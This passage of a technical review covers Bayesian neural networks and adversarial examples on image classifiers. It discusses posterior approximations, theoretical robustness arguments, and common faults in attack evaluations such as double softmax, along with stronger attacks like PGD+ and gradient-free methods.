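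They suggest that the chains may have explored the posterior poorly, and they report no convergence check such as R̂, so it is hard to blame the result on exact inference. An incompletely explored posterior looks narrower than it is. Slow exploration would also fit the decline with depth. Yet when they combined ten HMC runs from different starting points for a network with 20 hidden units, coverage hardly improved, so missing modes cannot easily explain the whole result. The model itself may have contributed. Its half-normal prior for the observation noise had a scale parameter of 0.001, whereas the noise in the data had a parameter of 0.25 in the same notation. A prior concentrated near zero noise narrows the posterior even if inference is perfect.

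Their finding in favour of mean-field inference also depends on the activation function, since with sigmoid units mean-field inference was the method that failed in wide networks, as described above. The result is weaker evidence about image classifiers than Klein's experiment or the CIFAR-10 comparison because the problem was one-dimensional regression. It does show that we can't assume HMC gives good uncertainty estimates without evidence that its chains have converged.

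Studies also disagree about the direction of the error. Thiagarajan and colleagues report that variational inference tends to overestimate uncertainty compared with HMC, and that its estimate often doesn't increase where training data are sparse. On CIFAR-10, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found that mean-field predictions were more confident than those of HMC. Both findings can be right, because the sign of the error depends on the input even in a model with two weights. The average error over test inputs can therefore be positive or negative, depending on the directions in which those inputs lie.

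### Newer ways to cut the cost

Several recent methods restrict the most computationally demanding part of inference to a small part of the network. Thiagarajan and colleagues first fit every weight by variational inference and measure how strongly each one affects the spread of the predictions. They then run HMC only on the influential weights and hold the rest at their fitted means. This let them apply the method to networks with tens to hundreds of thousands of parameters. The selection relies on the variational fit, so an influential weight that the first stage fails to identify stays fixed during HMC.

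Klein instead reduces the computation needed for prediction. One technique replaces repeated sampling from a mean-field posterior with a single calculation that treats activations as Gaussian and passes their means and variances through the network. On embedded processors it ran orders of magnitude faster than a simple sampling implementation, but it still treats the weights as independent. Another technique shares most of one network among several final layers and trains those layers to make different predictions. This gives an ensemble that needs little more computation than one network, and it was the fastest of the methods Klein compared.

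*Variational Routing* (Li and Wicker, 2026) applies variational inference to mixture-of-experts language models, which are much larger. In these models, a small router sends each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks. The method places a distribution on the router's scores and leaves the billions of other parameters fixed. Because a router chooses among at most about 64 sub-networks, one version of the method can model every correlation between scores, which the mean-field assumption would discard. Across three model families, the method reduced calibration error by up to 94%, raised AUROC on unfamiliar data by 12% and added less than 1% to the computation. It also made the router's choices 38% more stable under random input noise, but random noise is a much weaker test than perturbations chosen by an attacker.

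## Why might a Bayesian network be expected to be unsure about adversarial inputs?

An adversarial perturbation usually moves an image away from the region that the training data cover. Plausible weight settings must all fit the training labels, so their predictions agree inside that region but can differ outside it. Samples from a good approximate posterior should therefore disagree about the attacked image. Two theoretical arguments build on this intuition. One gives conditions under which no input can make a Bayesian network confidently wrong, and the other shows that the gradients an attacker follows can cancel when averaged over the posterior. Both assume exact or nearly exact inference, which real networks rarely have.

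### Disagreement away from the data

Suppose a classifier's log-odds are a weighted sum of the pixels. In every training image, 100 of those pixels are black, with value zero, and each of their weights has a standard Gaussian prior. The posterior of these weights is then the same as their prior, as it is for the weights on the corner pixels of MNIST. Suppose also that the remaining pixels of a clean image give the correct class log-odds of exactly 4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.98 and a total uncertainty of 0.09 nats.

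A single network that has random values for these 100 weights is easy to attack. The attacker raises the 50 or so pixels with negative weights by 0.3 each. The average size of a standard Gaussian weight is 0.8, so the log-odds fall by about 0.3 × 50 × 0.8 = 12, from 4 to −8, and the network predicts the wrong class with high confidence.

The posterior average has no such weakness, because each weight is as likely to be positive as negative. If the attacker raises all 100 pixels, the log-odds still have a mean of 4 but now have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.3²) = 3. The probability of the correct class drops to about 0.87, and total uncertainty rises to about 0.38 nats. The predicted label is still right, and the higher uncertainty is a sign that the input has changed.

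Some adversarial examples lie within the region where data occur. In the adversarial spheres problem, a synthetic benchmark from 2018, the two classes lie on concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space. A network can classify a huge test set perfectly and still be confidently wrong about some points on the spheres. A robust model therefore needs more than uncertainty away from the data.

### Two conditions that rule out adversarial examples

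Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, proved a result for two-class classifiers. They call a prediction confident if one class has a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is a tolerance such as 0.1, unrelated to the attacker's limit. They define an adversarial example as an input that the model classifies confidently and that either lies far from the training data or results from a small change that flips one confident label to the other. Low-confidence errors do not count because a user could reject them.

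Their two conditions are:

1. The network gives the correct label a probability of 1 on every training image, and on every transformed version of it that keeps the same label, such as a slightly shifted digit.
2. Epistemic uncertainty, measured by mutual information, rises fast enough away from these images. Each image has a ball around it in which the prediction stays confident, and outside all of these balls the mutual information exceeds H(ε), the entropy of a prediction of (ε, 1 − ε). For ε = 0.1, that threshold is 0.325 nats.

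The proof divides the input space into balls centred on training images and the region outside them. Inside each ball, the prediction is confident and matches the label of the image at the centre. Such a ball always exists because the network's output is continuous, so it stays close to 1 near the image. Outside the balls, mutual information exceeds H(ε). Total uncertainty is at least as large, so the probability of each class lies between ε and 1 − ε, and no prediction is confident. An adversarial example requires a confident prediction with the wrong label, so neither region can contain one.

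The first condition excludes a model that would have no adversarial examples but would be useless, because it rejects everything except copies of its training images. On the spheres, a Bayesian network with no built-in symmetry would be unsure about almost every new point, while a network that treats all rotations of a point alike would need only one training point per sphere.

The proof is short because the second condition contains most of the conclusion. Gal and Smith acknowledge that they did not prove that any real network meets this condition, and that some priors let uncertainty grow too slowly. The result is also not specific to Bayesian inference. A nearest-neighbour classifier that rejects distant inputs can meet both conditions with a suitable distance measure. The theorem is useful because it shows that an approximation has to raise uncertainty everywhere away from the data.

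### HMC on images of known density

To test the second condition, Gal and Smith built a dataset, Manifold MNIST, in which they knew how probable each image was. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, to represent each MNIST digit by two numbers. They placed a small Gaussian on the point for each 0, 1 and 4, drew 5,000 points from the mixture of these Gaussians, and decoded them into training images.

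When they attacked an ordinary network, the density of the images fell as the perturbation grew, in line with the intuition. They then ran HMC on a small convolutional network, calculated its mutual information across a grid of the two-dimensional map, and found that it was high where density was low.

They also attacked the HMC network directly with the momentum iterative method, an iterated version of FGSM that had won a 2017 competition. As a control, they added random noise of the same size.

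| Limit on the perturbation | Network | Labels changed by attack | Labels changed by noise | Entropy under attack | Entropy under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | HMC | 14% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | Ordinary | 52% | 3% | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | HMC | 32% | 23% | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | Ordinary | 97% | 3% | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The attack damaged the HMC network little more than noise did. At the smaller limit, the HMC and ordinary networks had almost the same entropy under attack. At the larger limit, the HMC network's entropy kept rising, while the ordinary network's fell to 0.03, as expected when an attack continues well past the class boundary.

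Two features of the experiment weaken the evidence that entropy can detect attacks. Noise alone raised the HMC network's entropy to 0.53, so a threshold that caught most attacked images would also reject many noisy ones. The attacker also computed each gradient from a single fresh weight sample, which gives a less reliable direction than averaging many samples, so some of the apparent robustness may come from a weak attack.

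Dropout failed the second condition. On ordinary MNIST, the map of its mutual information had "holes", places far from the training data where its mutual information was close to zero but HMC's was not. Gal and Smith searched the map for points in these holes and decoded them into meaningless images. Of these, 76% received a probability above 0.9 for some digit, compared with 60% of meaningless images made with FGSM, though the sample was only 15 images. HMC had no visible holes, but a two-dimensional map covers a tiny part of a 784-dimensional space and could easily miss some.

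Averaging several dropout networks trained from different starting points raised the uncertainty in some of the regions where a single network was wrongly confident. Using mutual information to detect attacked photographs of cats and dogs gave an AUROC of 0.63 with one dropout network and 0.77 with an ensemble of five. One would expect this improvement if the separately trained networks had reached different modes of the posterior.

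### Five ways of doing inference on the spheres

*Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (Bekasov and Murray, 2018) compared approximations on the spheres problem with 500 dimensions and 1,000 training points. The model was logistic regression on the squares of the inputs, and the reference method was slice sampling, which like HMC is exact in the limit of infinite running time. Some later papers nevertheless cite the work as evidence about Bayesian neural networks under HMC. Because the model is simple, differences between methods cannot come from difficulties in training a deep network.

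The attacker could search a whole sphere for the point with the highest probability of the wrong class. The last column gives this probability at the same point, recomputed with a fresh set of weight samples.

| Method | Average probability of the correct class, ordinary points | Highest probability of the wrong class | Same point, fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 1.000 | 0.999 | – |
| Laplace | 0.501 | 0.499 | – |
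| Bootstrap ensemble | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| Slice sampling | 0.976 | 0.558 | 0.205 |
| Variational, full covariance | 0.991 | 0.606 | 0.516 |
| Variational, hierarchical | 0.978 | 0.678 | 0.561 |
| Slice sampling, prior with symmetry | 1.000 | 0.341 | 0.301 |

With accurate sampling, the Bayesian network was unsure about adversarial inputs, as expected. Even at the worst point the attacker could find, it gave the wrong class a probability of only 0.558, close to an even split, and it remained confident on ordinary points. The bootstrap ensemble, which trains each member on a random resample of the data, was almost as easy to fool as a single model.

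The Laplace approximation gave predictions near 50% for all inputs. Many steep boundaries fit the training points equally well, so the posterior is flat around its mode, and a Gaussian with the same curvature is far too wide. The approximation's low confidence under attack doesn't help detect adversarial inputs, because its confidence on ordinary inputs is just as low.

Variational inference seems nearly as good as sampling in the third column but not in the fourth. The point that fooled one set of slice samples had a wrong-class probability of only 0.205 under a fresh set, so the attacker had exploited those particular samples. Under variational inference the probability was 0.516, which suggests that much of the weakness came from the approximate posterior itself. Being unable to predict the defender's samples would therefore weaken an attack much more against slice sampling than against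 variational inference.

A closer fit to the posterior did not guarantee better uncertainty. The first variational fit gave almost no probability to large weights, which the correct solution needs. The hierarchical version fixed this, yet the attacker did slightly better against it. Changing the prior helped more. Bekasov and Murray let all the weights share an unknown mean, which reflects that every direction on a sphere is equivalent. With that prior, the correct class still had a probability of about 0.66 at the worst point. This supports Gal and Smith's emphasis on building in the right symmetries, although nobody can list all the symmetries of photographs.

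### Why the gradients can cancel

That difficulty led Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, to a different argument, about the direction the attacker follows. It assumes that real images lie on a smooth surface of lower dimension than the space of all possible pixel values. The network is extremely wide, has unlimited training data and fits them perfectly. The argument then has three steps:

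1. Every weight setting in the posterior has zero loss everywhere on the surface. The loss is therefore constant along the surface, and any gradient at a real image must point straight off it.
2. For each weight setting whose gradient at that image is v, another setting exists that makes identical predictions on the surface but has gradient −v. One can construct it by adding a function that is zero on the surface and reverses the slope at the image. A sufficiently wide network can represent the sum.
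3. If the prior is uninformative, the two settings have equal posterior density because they fit the data equally well. Their gradients cancel, and the average gradient is zero.

The third step has a gap, because finding one opposite for each weight setting does not show that settings with gradient v and settings with gradient −v have the same total probability. In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) describe the 2020 result as a conjecture on this point and give a proof under different assumptions.

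Another problem is that the claim can be trivial when stated in terms of the loss. A loss that is never negative and equals zero at an image has its minimum there, so for a smooth network the loss gradient is zero even without averaging. The claim is informative when stated for the network's output before it is converted to a probability, because that output can have a steep slope even where the loss is negligible. Bortolussi and colleagues prove their theorem for this output.

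Their proof uses the fact that an infinitely wide Bayesian network with independent Gaussian priors is a Gaussian process. This is a distribution over functions in which the outputs at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel K(x, x′) gives the covariance between the outputs at two inputs. After training on x₁, …, x_N, the average output at x is

m(x) = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

where the coefficients aᵢ depend on the training data but not on x. For fully connected networks, K depends only on the dot products x·x, x·x′ and x′·x′. Its gradient with respect to x is

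∇ₓK(x, x′) = 2D₁x + D₂x′

where D₁ and D₂ are the derivatives of K with respect to the first two dot products. Now suppose that the surface is flat and passes through the origin, and let v be a direction at right angles to it. Then v·x = 0 and v·xᵢ = 0 for every training image, so v·∇ₓK(x, xᵢ) = 0. Every term in the slope of m along v vanishes.

This version holds for any amount of training data, but only for the part of the gradient that points off the surface. The part along the surface disappears only if the network also has negligible loss there. The flatness assumption is strong, because a blend of two digits is not usually a digit. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately on a curved surface if only nearby training images affect each prediction.

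The same calculation links the theorem to uncertainty, because it implies that the slope off the surface has zero covariance with the output at every point on the surface. For Gaussian variables, zero covariance means independence, so training on the surface leaves the slope's prior distribution unchanged. The slope's average is zero only because that prior is symmetric, as it was for the weights of the 100 black pixels. Bortolussi and colleagues stress that the slope's variance is generally not zero. Individual weight samples therefore remain vulnerable, and their predictions differ more as the input moves away from the surface.

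They checked this on a regression problem with two inputs and training data on the line x₁ = x₂. Under HMC, the average slope across the line was 0.056 with 16 hidden units, 0.061 with 64 and 0.013 with 512, compared with about 1.2 along the line. Networks trained by ordinary gradient descent had slopes across the line of 0.434, 0.261 and 0.123 at the same widths. The widest networks had the smallest slopes under both methods, but the HMC slopes were much closer to zero. Both papers also report experiments on MNIST and FashionMNIST, which other researchers later re-tested.

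### From a zero gradient to an actual attack

Carbone and colleagues concluded that any gradient-based attack would be ineffective in the limit. Their theorem supports a narrower claim, because it describes the gradient only at the original image. FGSM uses that gradient, but PGD calculates a new one at every step. The version of PGD that Mądry and colleagues used also starts from a random point near the image. That point is almost certainly off the surface, so the theorem does not cover even this version's first step.

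With the kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2), a Gaussian process's gradient can return quickly away from a flat surface. At a perpendicular distance d from the surface, the average output is e^(−d²/2) times its value m on the surface. Its slope is −d e^(−d²/2) m, which is zero at d = 0 but −0.61m at d = 1. Moving straight off the surface does not change the label for this kernel, since the average output shrinks towards zero without changing sign, and the output's variance rises. Other kernels do not guarantee this, and an attacker can combine movement off the surface with movement along it.

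A model can have adversarial examples even where its gradient is zero. Bekasov and Murray found that the MAP model's predictions on the spheres were so extreme at typical points that the gradient of the probability was zero to machine precision. When they followed the gradient of the log-odds instead, they found a point where the model gave the wrong class a probability of 0.999. Attacks that use no gradients also avoid this problem.

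A further question is which gradient vanishes. Carbone and colleagues average the loss gradients of the separate weight samples, whereas an attacker should target the loss of the averaged prediction. Let p_m be the probability that sample m gives the correct label, and let L_m = −ln p_m. Then

∇(−ln p̄) = Σ [p_m / (p₁ + … + p_M)] ∇L_m

so samples with a higher p_m count for more. In the theorem's limit, all samples agree at the original image, the weights are equal and both gradients are zero. In a finite network they can differ. If one sample has p = 0.9 and a gradient of +1 for some pixel, and another has p = 0.1 and a gradient of −1, the plain average is zero but the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An attack that follows the plain average can therefore stall although the defender's actual prediction is still vulnerable.

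Using a finite number of samples causes a similar problem. With 100 samples, the average weight on each black pixel in the first example is typically about a tenth as large as one sample's weight. FGSM still takes a full step because it uses only the gradient's sign. This step would lower the average log-odds under those samples from 4 to about 2.8, but on average it would not lower the log-odds under fresh samples. Slice sampling showed the same pattern on the spheres.

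### Which approximations keep the cancellation

The theorem assumes the true posterior. Carbone and colleagues think it unlikely that this is the only distribution with the property, and expect variational inference to offer some protection in practice, without any guarantee. The example with 100 black pixels suggests what to expect from each method, at least in a linear model:

- Mean-field inference returns the unused weights to their prior, so the average slope is zero and the disagreement remains.
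- MAP training with a penalty on large weights sets the unused weights to zero. The average slope is zero, but there is no disagreement to raise the uncertainty.
- A deep ensemble trained without such a penalty leaves each member's unused weights at their random starting values. These cancel only gradually. If they have a standard deviation of 1, an ensemble of five still falls from log-odds of 4 to about −1.4 under attack.
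- MC dropout applied to one such network can switch a weight off but never reverse its sign, so the leftover slope does not cancel at all.

Mean-field inference does worse when the unused direction combines several pixels. In the earlier example, where two pixels always had the same value in training, the mean-field fit has the correct average slope of zero in the direction (1, −1) but only a hundredth of the exact posterior's variance. An approximation can keep the cancellation that the theorem describes but lose almost all the uncertainty that would help detect an attack. A small average gradient is therefore poor evidence that a method's uncertainty is reliable.

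Making the network very wide does not fix mean-field inference either, because with sigmoid-like activations the average gradient vanishes but the network also loses everything it learned from the data.

Carbone and colleagues expect bootstrap ensembles to fail because resampling the data creates variation along the surface the data lie on, but not off it. They cite Bekasov and Murray in support, but the attack in that paper searched only the surface of the spheres. The members of its bootstrap ensemble disagreed too little between training points, which is a separate weakness.

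### Does a tighter prior help?

Since the prior determines how the network behaves where data are absent, a better prior might make the network more robust. In *The Effect of Prior Lipschitz Continuity on the Adversarial Robustness*, Blaas and Roberts (2021) tried lowering the prior variance of the weights. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest change in its output per unit change in its input, so a small constant limits how much a small perturbation can change the output. Blaas and Roberts proved that, under mean-field inference, an upper bound on this constant falls as the prior variance falls.

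They trained networks with three hidden layers of 32, 64 and 32 units on 5,000 images from each dataset, then attacked the networks with 20 steps of PGD at a perturbation limit of 0.1. The loss in the table is the negative log-likelihood on attacked images.

| Prior variance | MNIST accuracy, clean | MNIST accuracy, attacked | MNIST loss, attacked | FashionMNIST accuracy, clean | FashionMNIST accuracy, attacked | FashionMNIST loss, attacked |
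|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 2.3 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 94.5% | 23.6% | 3.6 | 83.4% | 6.2% | 6.9 |
| 1 | 94.8% | 30.9% | 6.6 | 82.7% | 8.3% | 19.0 |
| 10 | 93.3% | 20.5% | 18.5 | 80.5% | 8.8% | 17.5 |

A clear trade-off between accuracy and robustness appears only at a variance of 0.01, where the network learned nothing. It gives every image the same prediction, with each class at about 10%, so its loss is ln 10 ≈ 2.3 and no attack can change its label. Among the networks that did learn, robust accuracy on MNIST was highest at the middle variance, and on FashionMNIST it was below 9% for all of them.

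The prior had a much larger effect on how confident the mistakes were. On MNIST, a loss of 3.6 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.03 for the correct label, and a loss of 18.5 to about one in a hundred million. A tighter prior therefore made the network less confident when it was wrong, but did not consistently reduce how often it was wrong. Blaas and Roberts suggest that the prior may also shrink the margin between the top two classes, which would offset the benefit of a smaller Lipschitz constant. However, they regard the mostly steady fall in loss as evidence against this explanation.

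## How must a Bayesian network be attacked for the result to count?

High robust accuracy can mean that the network resists attack or that the attack was weak. The two are easy to confuse in a Bayesian network because the attacker and the defender use different weight samples. If the attacker's gradient is noisy or wrong, the perturbation may do little more damage than random noise. Feng and colleagues checked the public code behind four papers that claimed Bayesian networks were robust and found faults in all of it. After fixing the faults, they could not reproduce the claims.

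### Which gradient to follow

As the previous section explained, an attacker should raise −ln p̄, the loss of the averaged prediction. If p_m is the probability that weight sample m gives the true class, the gradient of this loss is

∇(−ln p̄) = −Σ ∇p_m / Σ p_m

Each sample's own loss is L_m = −ln p_m, so ∇p_m = −p_m ∇L_m. Substituting this gives the weighted formula from the previous section:

∇(−ln p̄) = Σ p_m ∇L_m / Σ p_m

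Weighting each sample by p_m makes sense for an attacker, because the true-class probability can't fall much further in a sample where it is already near zero. The plain average of the gradients, (1/M) Σ ∇L_m, weights every sample equally, but with cross-entropy the samples that are already wrong often dominate it. If z_m is the log-odds of the true class, then ∇L_m = −(1 − p_m)∇z_m, and the factor 1 − p_m is largest for those samples.

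Suppose two samples have equal and opposite slopes along one pixel:

| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true class | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Slope of the log-odds | −1 | +1 |
| Gradient of the sample's loss | +0.1 | −0.99 |
| Weight in the plain average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight in the loss of the averaged prediction | 0.989 | 0.011 |

FGSM would darken the pixel if it followed the plain average, (0.1 − 0.99)/2 = −0.445, but brighten it if it followed the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss, (0.9 × 0.1 − 0.01 × 0.99)/0.91 = +0.088. If the slopes stay constant, brightening the pixel by 0.1 raises the loss from 0.787 to 0.797, while darkening it by 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.779. An attacker who follows the plain average therefore makes the defender's prediction slightly better.

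The plain average is the gradient of the average loss, which can grow without much effect on the prediction. If an attack cuts sample 2's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001, the average loss almost doubles, from 2.36 to 4.66, but the averaged probability only falls from 0.455 to 0.450.

Researchers who test randomised defences call the correct approach expectation over transformation. Rawat and colleagues derived the weighted formula in 2017 and used it with 100 weight samples in a one-step attack on MNIST. They also tried the plain average and found that uncertainty behaved similarly. The two gradients are close when the samples agree but can differ when they disagree, which is when a Bayesian network's uncertainty is supposed to be most useful. Däubener and Fischer (2022) point out in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* that the two gradients are identical for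 a loss that is linear in the network's output, but cross-entropy is not linear.

The correct gradient takes no more computation. FGSM and PGD use only its sign, which the denominator Σ p_m doesn't affect because it is always positive, so the attacker can add up −∇p_m one sample at a time.

### How many weight samples the attacker needs

Suppose the gradient for some pixel varies between samples with a standard deviation five times its mean. One sample then gives the correct sign about 58% of the time, an average of ten samples about 74%, and an average of 100 about 98%. The noise in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many.

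Däubener, Frank and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks*, noted that an iterated attack reduces this problem because it draws new samples at every step. Feng and colleagues used ten samples per step in a 40-step PGD attack, or 400 draws in total, and saw no need for more. Each step's draws apply to a slightly different image, but errors in one step can still cancel errors in another.

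Däubener and Fischer worked out when an attack computed on one set of samples fails against another. For a classifier with linear outputs, let the margin be the true class's lead over a rival class, let g be the length of the margin's gradient, and let α be the angle between the attacker's direction and the direction that shrinks the defender's margin fastest. The attack must travel a distance of

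margin / (g cos α)

to make the rival class win. With a margin of 2 and g = 4, a perfectly aimed attack needs a distance of 0.5. If the aim is off by 60 degrees, it needs 1, and if it is off by 90 degrees or more, it never succeeds. More attack samples reduce the angle, but some misalignment remains because the attacker can't predict the defender's draw.

Däubener and Fischer found that the number of samples a defender uses for prediction hardly affects robustness, even though fewer samples should make the decision boundary less predictable. On FashionMNIST, a variational network had a robust accuracy of 35.8% with one sample and 36.5% with 100. They explain that fewer samples increase the angle between the attack and the defender's gradient but also make the gradient longer, and on average the two effects cancel.

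The spread of the posterior affects how robust a network appears. Another network had the same architecture as the variational network but was trained by a different method, and its predictions varied about two and a half times as much between samples. Under a one-step attack with 100 samples, its robust accuracy was 48.0%, compared with 36.5% for the variational network. Its average gradient was also slightly shorter, so the extra spread may not explain the whole gap. However, the result shows how an approximation with more varied samples can seem more robust partly because its gradient is harder to estimate.

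### How software can hide the gradient

Gradient masking occurs when a network has adversarial examples but its gradients give no useful direction for finding them. A common cause in Bayesian networks is applying softmax twice. Softmax converts a network's raw outputs, called logits, into probabilities. Standard attack packages are designed to take logits and apply softmax themselves. But a Bayesian network has to average probabilities, so its output has already been through softmax, and the package applies it again.

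With ten classes, a certain prediction has one output of 1 and nine of 0. The second softmax turns the 1 into e/(e + 9) = 0.23 and each 0 into 0.085. The attack's loss can then range only from 1.46 to 2.46, whereas the correct loss starts at 0 and has no upper limit. The gradient also shrinks as the true class's probability approaches zero, so an attack may stop making progress soon after the predicted label changes.

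Feng and colleagues found this error in every codebase they examined. The damage depends on the network. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, and with two classes the second softmax cannot reverse that sign for any pixel. With ten classes, it can do so only for pixels that mostly move probability between wrong classes. The damage is greater if the gradient is already so small that the computer rounds it to zero, because the sign of zero is zero and the pixel doesn't move.

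Very large logits cause such rounding. The usual single-precision format cannot store positive numbers much smaller than 10^−45. If the true class's logit is more than about 104 above all the others, the other classes' probabilities become exactly zero, and so does the gradient. The networks in Carbone and colleagues' code had logits large enough for this to happen on many images, and the code also followed the plain average of the gradients. Feng and colleagues divided the logits by 100 while computing the attack, then tested the resulting images on the original network. Dividing by 100 reduces a gap of 500 to 5, so the other class has a probability of about 0.7% and the gradient is usable.

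Däubener and colleagues also found that their networks were too confident for the usual loss to have a gradient, so they switched to one that compares the logits directly, without softmax.

This rounding is easy to mistake for the cancellation that Carbone and colleagues' theorem predicts, since the measured gradient is close to zero in both cases. A researcher can tell the two apart by averaging the slopes of the logits over the weight samples. Under the theorem this average is also close to zero, but rounding in the softmax does not affect it.

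### Faults in the test set-up

Batch normalisation rescales a unit's values by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. During training, these come from the current batch of images, and afterwards the network should use fixed values stored from training. Smith and Gal's 2018 code for detecting attacked photographs of cats and dogs left the batch normalisation layers in training mode. It also put clean, attacked and noisy images in separate batches, so an image's uncertainty depended on the group it came from. If an attack raised a unit's value by 3 on every image, the batch mean would also rise by 3, and subtracting it would remove the change. The mistake is easy to make because one software setting often controls both batch normalisation, which should be fixed at test time, and dropout, which must stay random for MC dropout.

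The same code made its control images by adding noise to images with pixel values from 0 to 255, but it then clipped the values to between 0 and 1, which made the noisy images nearly identical. The network's epistemic uncertainty on them was very low, and this made the detector look better than it was.

PGD can also fail because of its step size. Code that Zhang and colleagues released in 2021 computed the gradient from a single weight sample and used a step size that Feng and colleagues give as 10,000, though the line of code they reproduce sets it to 100,000. The perturbation limit was at most 0.3, so each step moved every pixel with a nonzero gradient to one end of its permitted range. Suppose the loss is highest when a pixel has changed by +0.1. A step from +0.3 moves the pixel to −0.3, and the next step moves it back to +0.3, so the attack never gets near the maximum. Feng and colleagues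 instead used a step size of a tenth of the limit. Steps can also be too small. For example, 15 steps of 0.001 can change a pixel by at most 0.015, even if the limit is 0.3.

### PGD+: first the label, then the uncertainty

An ordinary PGD attack is incomplete if the defender rejects uncertain inputs, because a misclassified image does no harm if the system sets it aside. Feng and colleagues designed PGD+ for such systems. It has two stages:

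1. Take 40 PGD steps that raise the loss on the label the network originally predicted.
2. Starting from the resulting image, take 40 steps that lower total uncertainty.

Both stages use ten weight samples per step and keep every pixel within the same limit of its value in the clean image. The attacker does not need to know the correct label.

The order matters because total uncertainty usually has to rise at the class boundary before it can fall. An attack that lowered uncertainty from the start would push the image back towards its correct, confident prediction. Once the label is wrong, lowering uncertainty makes the network more confident in the error. Feng and colleagues found that PGD+ was stronger than 80 steps aimed only at the label or an attack on a weighted sum of the two goals.

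The second stage usually helped the attacker. With a small convolutional network on MNIST, it reduced the ASA of mean-field inference from 35.3% to 20.3% and that of FSVI from 38.8% to 17.5%. But for MC dropout, ASA was slightly higher under PGD+ (27.3%) than under plain PGD (24.6%).

Later results labelled PGD+ may refer to a different attack. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, used 25 steps against the label followed by 25 steps that raise entropy. Raising entropy suited one of their experiments, which aimed to make a system reject familiar digits while accepting foreign images, but it makes for a weak attack on accuracy. An undefended variational network on MNIST had 6% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD but 53% under this version of PGD+, probably because the second stage pulled many images back over the class boundary to the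 correct class. The 53% is therefore no evidence of robustness to Feng and colleagues' attack. An attacker can also target the whole predictive distribution, as the same group did in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025).

### Attacks through the mean weights, and what sampling costs

The computation for an attack grows roughly with the number of steps times the number of weight samples per step, because each sample needs its own forward and backward pass. PGD+ with ten samples takes 800 such passes per image, compared with 40 for a 40-step attack on an ordinary network.

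Däubener and colleagues tried to avoid this by giving every weight its posterior mean and attacking the resulting ordinary network. They then tested the attacked images on the Bayesian network, which predicted with 50 samples. They used small convolutional networks trained by mean-field inference. The table gives the time to attack one batch of images, with PGD taking ten steps.

| Attack | Weight samples per step | MNIST | FashionMNIST |
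|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM on the mean weights | None | 88 ms | 107 ms |
| FGSM | 1 | 122 ms | 119 ms |
| FGSM | 5 | 366 ms | 504 ms |
| FGSM | 10 | 614 ms | 996 ms |
| FGSM | 20 | 1,128 ms | 1,981 ms |
| PGD | 1 | 699 ms | 1,068 ms |
| PGD | 5 | 3,184 ms | 5,016 ms |
| PGD | 15 | 8,507 ms | 14,771 ms |

FGSM on the mean weights was about as strong as FGSM with five samples on MNIST and seven on FashionMNIST. The sign of the mean-weight gradient matched that of a 100-sample reference for about 70% of pixels, more than with ten samples. FGSM on the mean weights was stronger than PGD with one sample per step. PGD with two samples per step was equally strong on FashionMNIST and stronger on MNIST, and PGD with more samples was stronger on both.

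Running PGD on the mean weights weakened the attack because the perturbation became too specific to that one network. Däubener and colleagues therefore recommend their method mainly as a quick baseline, for example to compare many designs. It also saves time in adversarial training, where the network learns from attacked images. On MNIST, training took 134 seconds with the mean-weight attack and 1,067 seconds with ten-sample PGD, but PGD with five or ten samples produced more robust networks.

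The method suits a posterior with a single mode, where the mean is a good setting of the weights, but it can fail on samples from several modes. For example, in a network with output a·tanh(bx), the settings a = b = 1 and a = b = −1 give the same function, but their mean, a = b = 0, outputs zero for every input. Averaging HMC samples from separate modes could produce an equally useless network. A single network also has no disagreement between samples, so an attacker cannot use it to lower epistemic uncertainty directly.

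Even so, fixed weights can be a good starting point. When Feng and colleagues attacked Smith and Gal's dropout network with PGD, they noticed the gradients were shrinking. They turned dropout off, attacked the resulting ordinary network, and then turned dropout back on for 40 steps of attacking the uncertainty. This reduced accuracy to 2% and defeated the detector.

### Attacks without gradients

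If the gradient is masked, one way to find out is to attack without it. Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2021), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*, tried three approaches:

- A zeroth-order attack makes small changes to the image, measures how the loss responds, and uses the differences to estimate a gradient for FGSM or PGD.
- A surrogate attack trains an ordinary network to imitate the Bayesian one, using training images relabelled with the Bayesian network's predictions. The attacker then runs a gradient attack on the imitation.
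- A genetic algorithm starts with a set of random perturbations within the limit and scores each by how much it raises the loss. It keeps the better ones, combines them, changes some at random and repeats the process.

They tested these on fully connected networks trained with HMC, Bayes by Backprop, SWAG and two faster variational methods, VOGN and NoisyAdam. The limits were 0.1 for MNIST and 0.05 for FashionMNIST. The comparison attack was five-step PGD, which followed the average gradient over the posterior.

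The genetic algorithm did best against HMC on both datasets. On MNIST, HMC networks still classified about 95% of the images correctly under PGD, and the genetic algorithm made them misclassify up to 40% of those images. On FashionMNIST, its advantage over PGD was up to 30%. The surrogate attack also beat PGD against HMC on MNIST, despite not using the Bayesian network to search for a perturbation. The zeroth-order attack was only about as good as PGD, perhaps because it estimates the same uninformative gradient.

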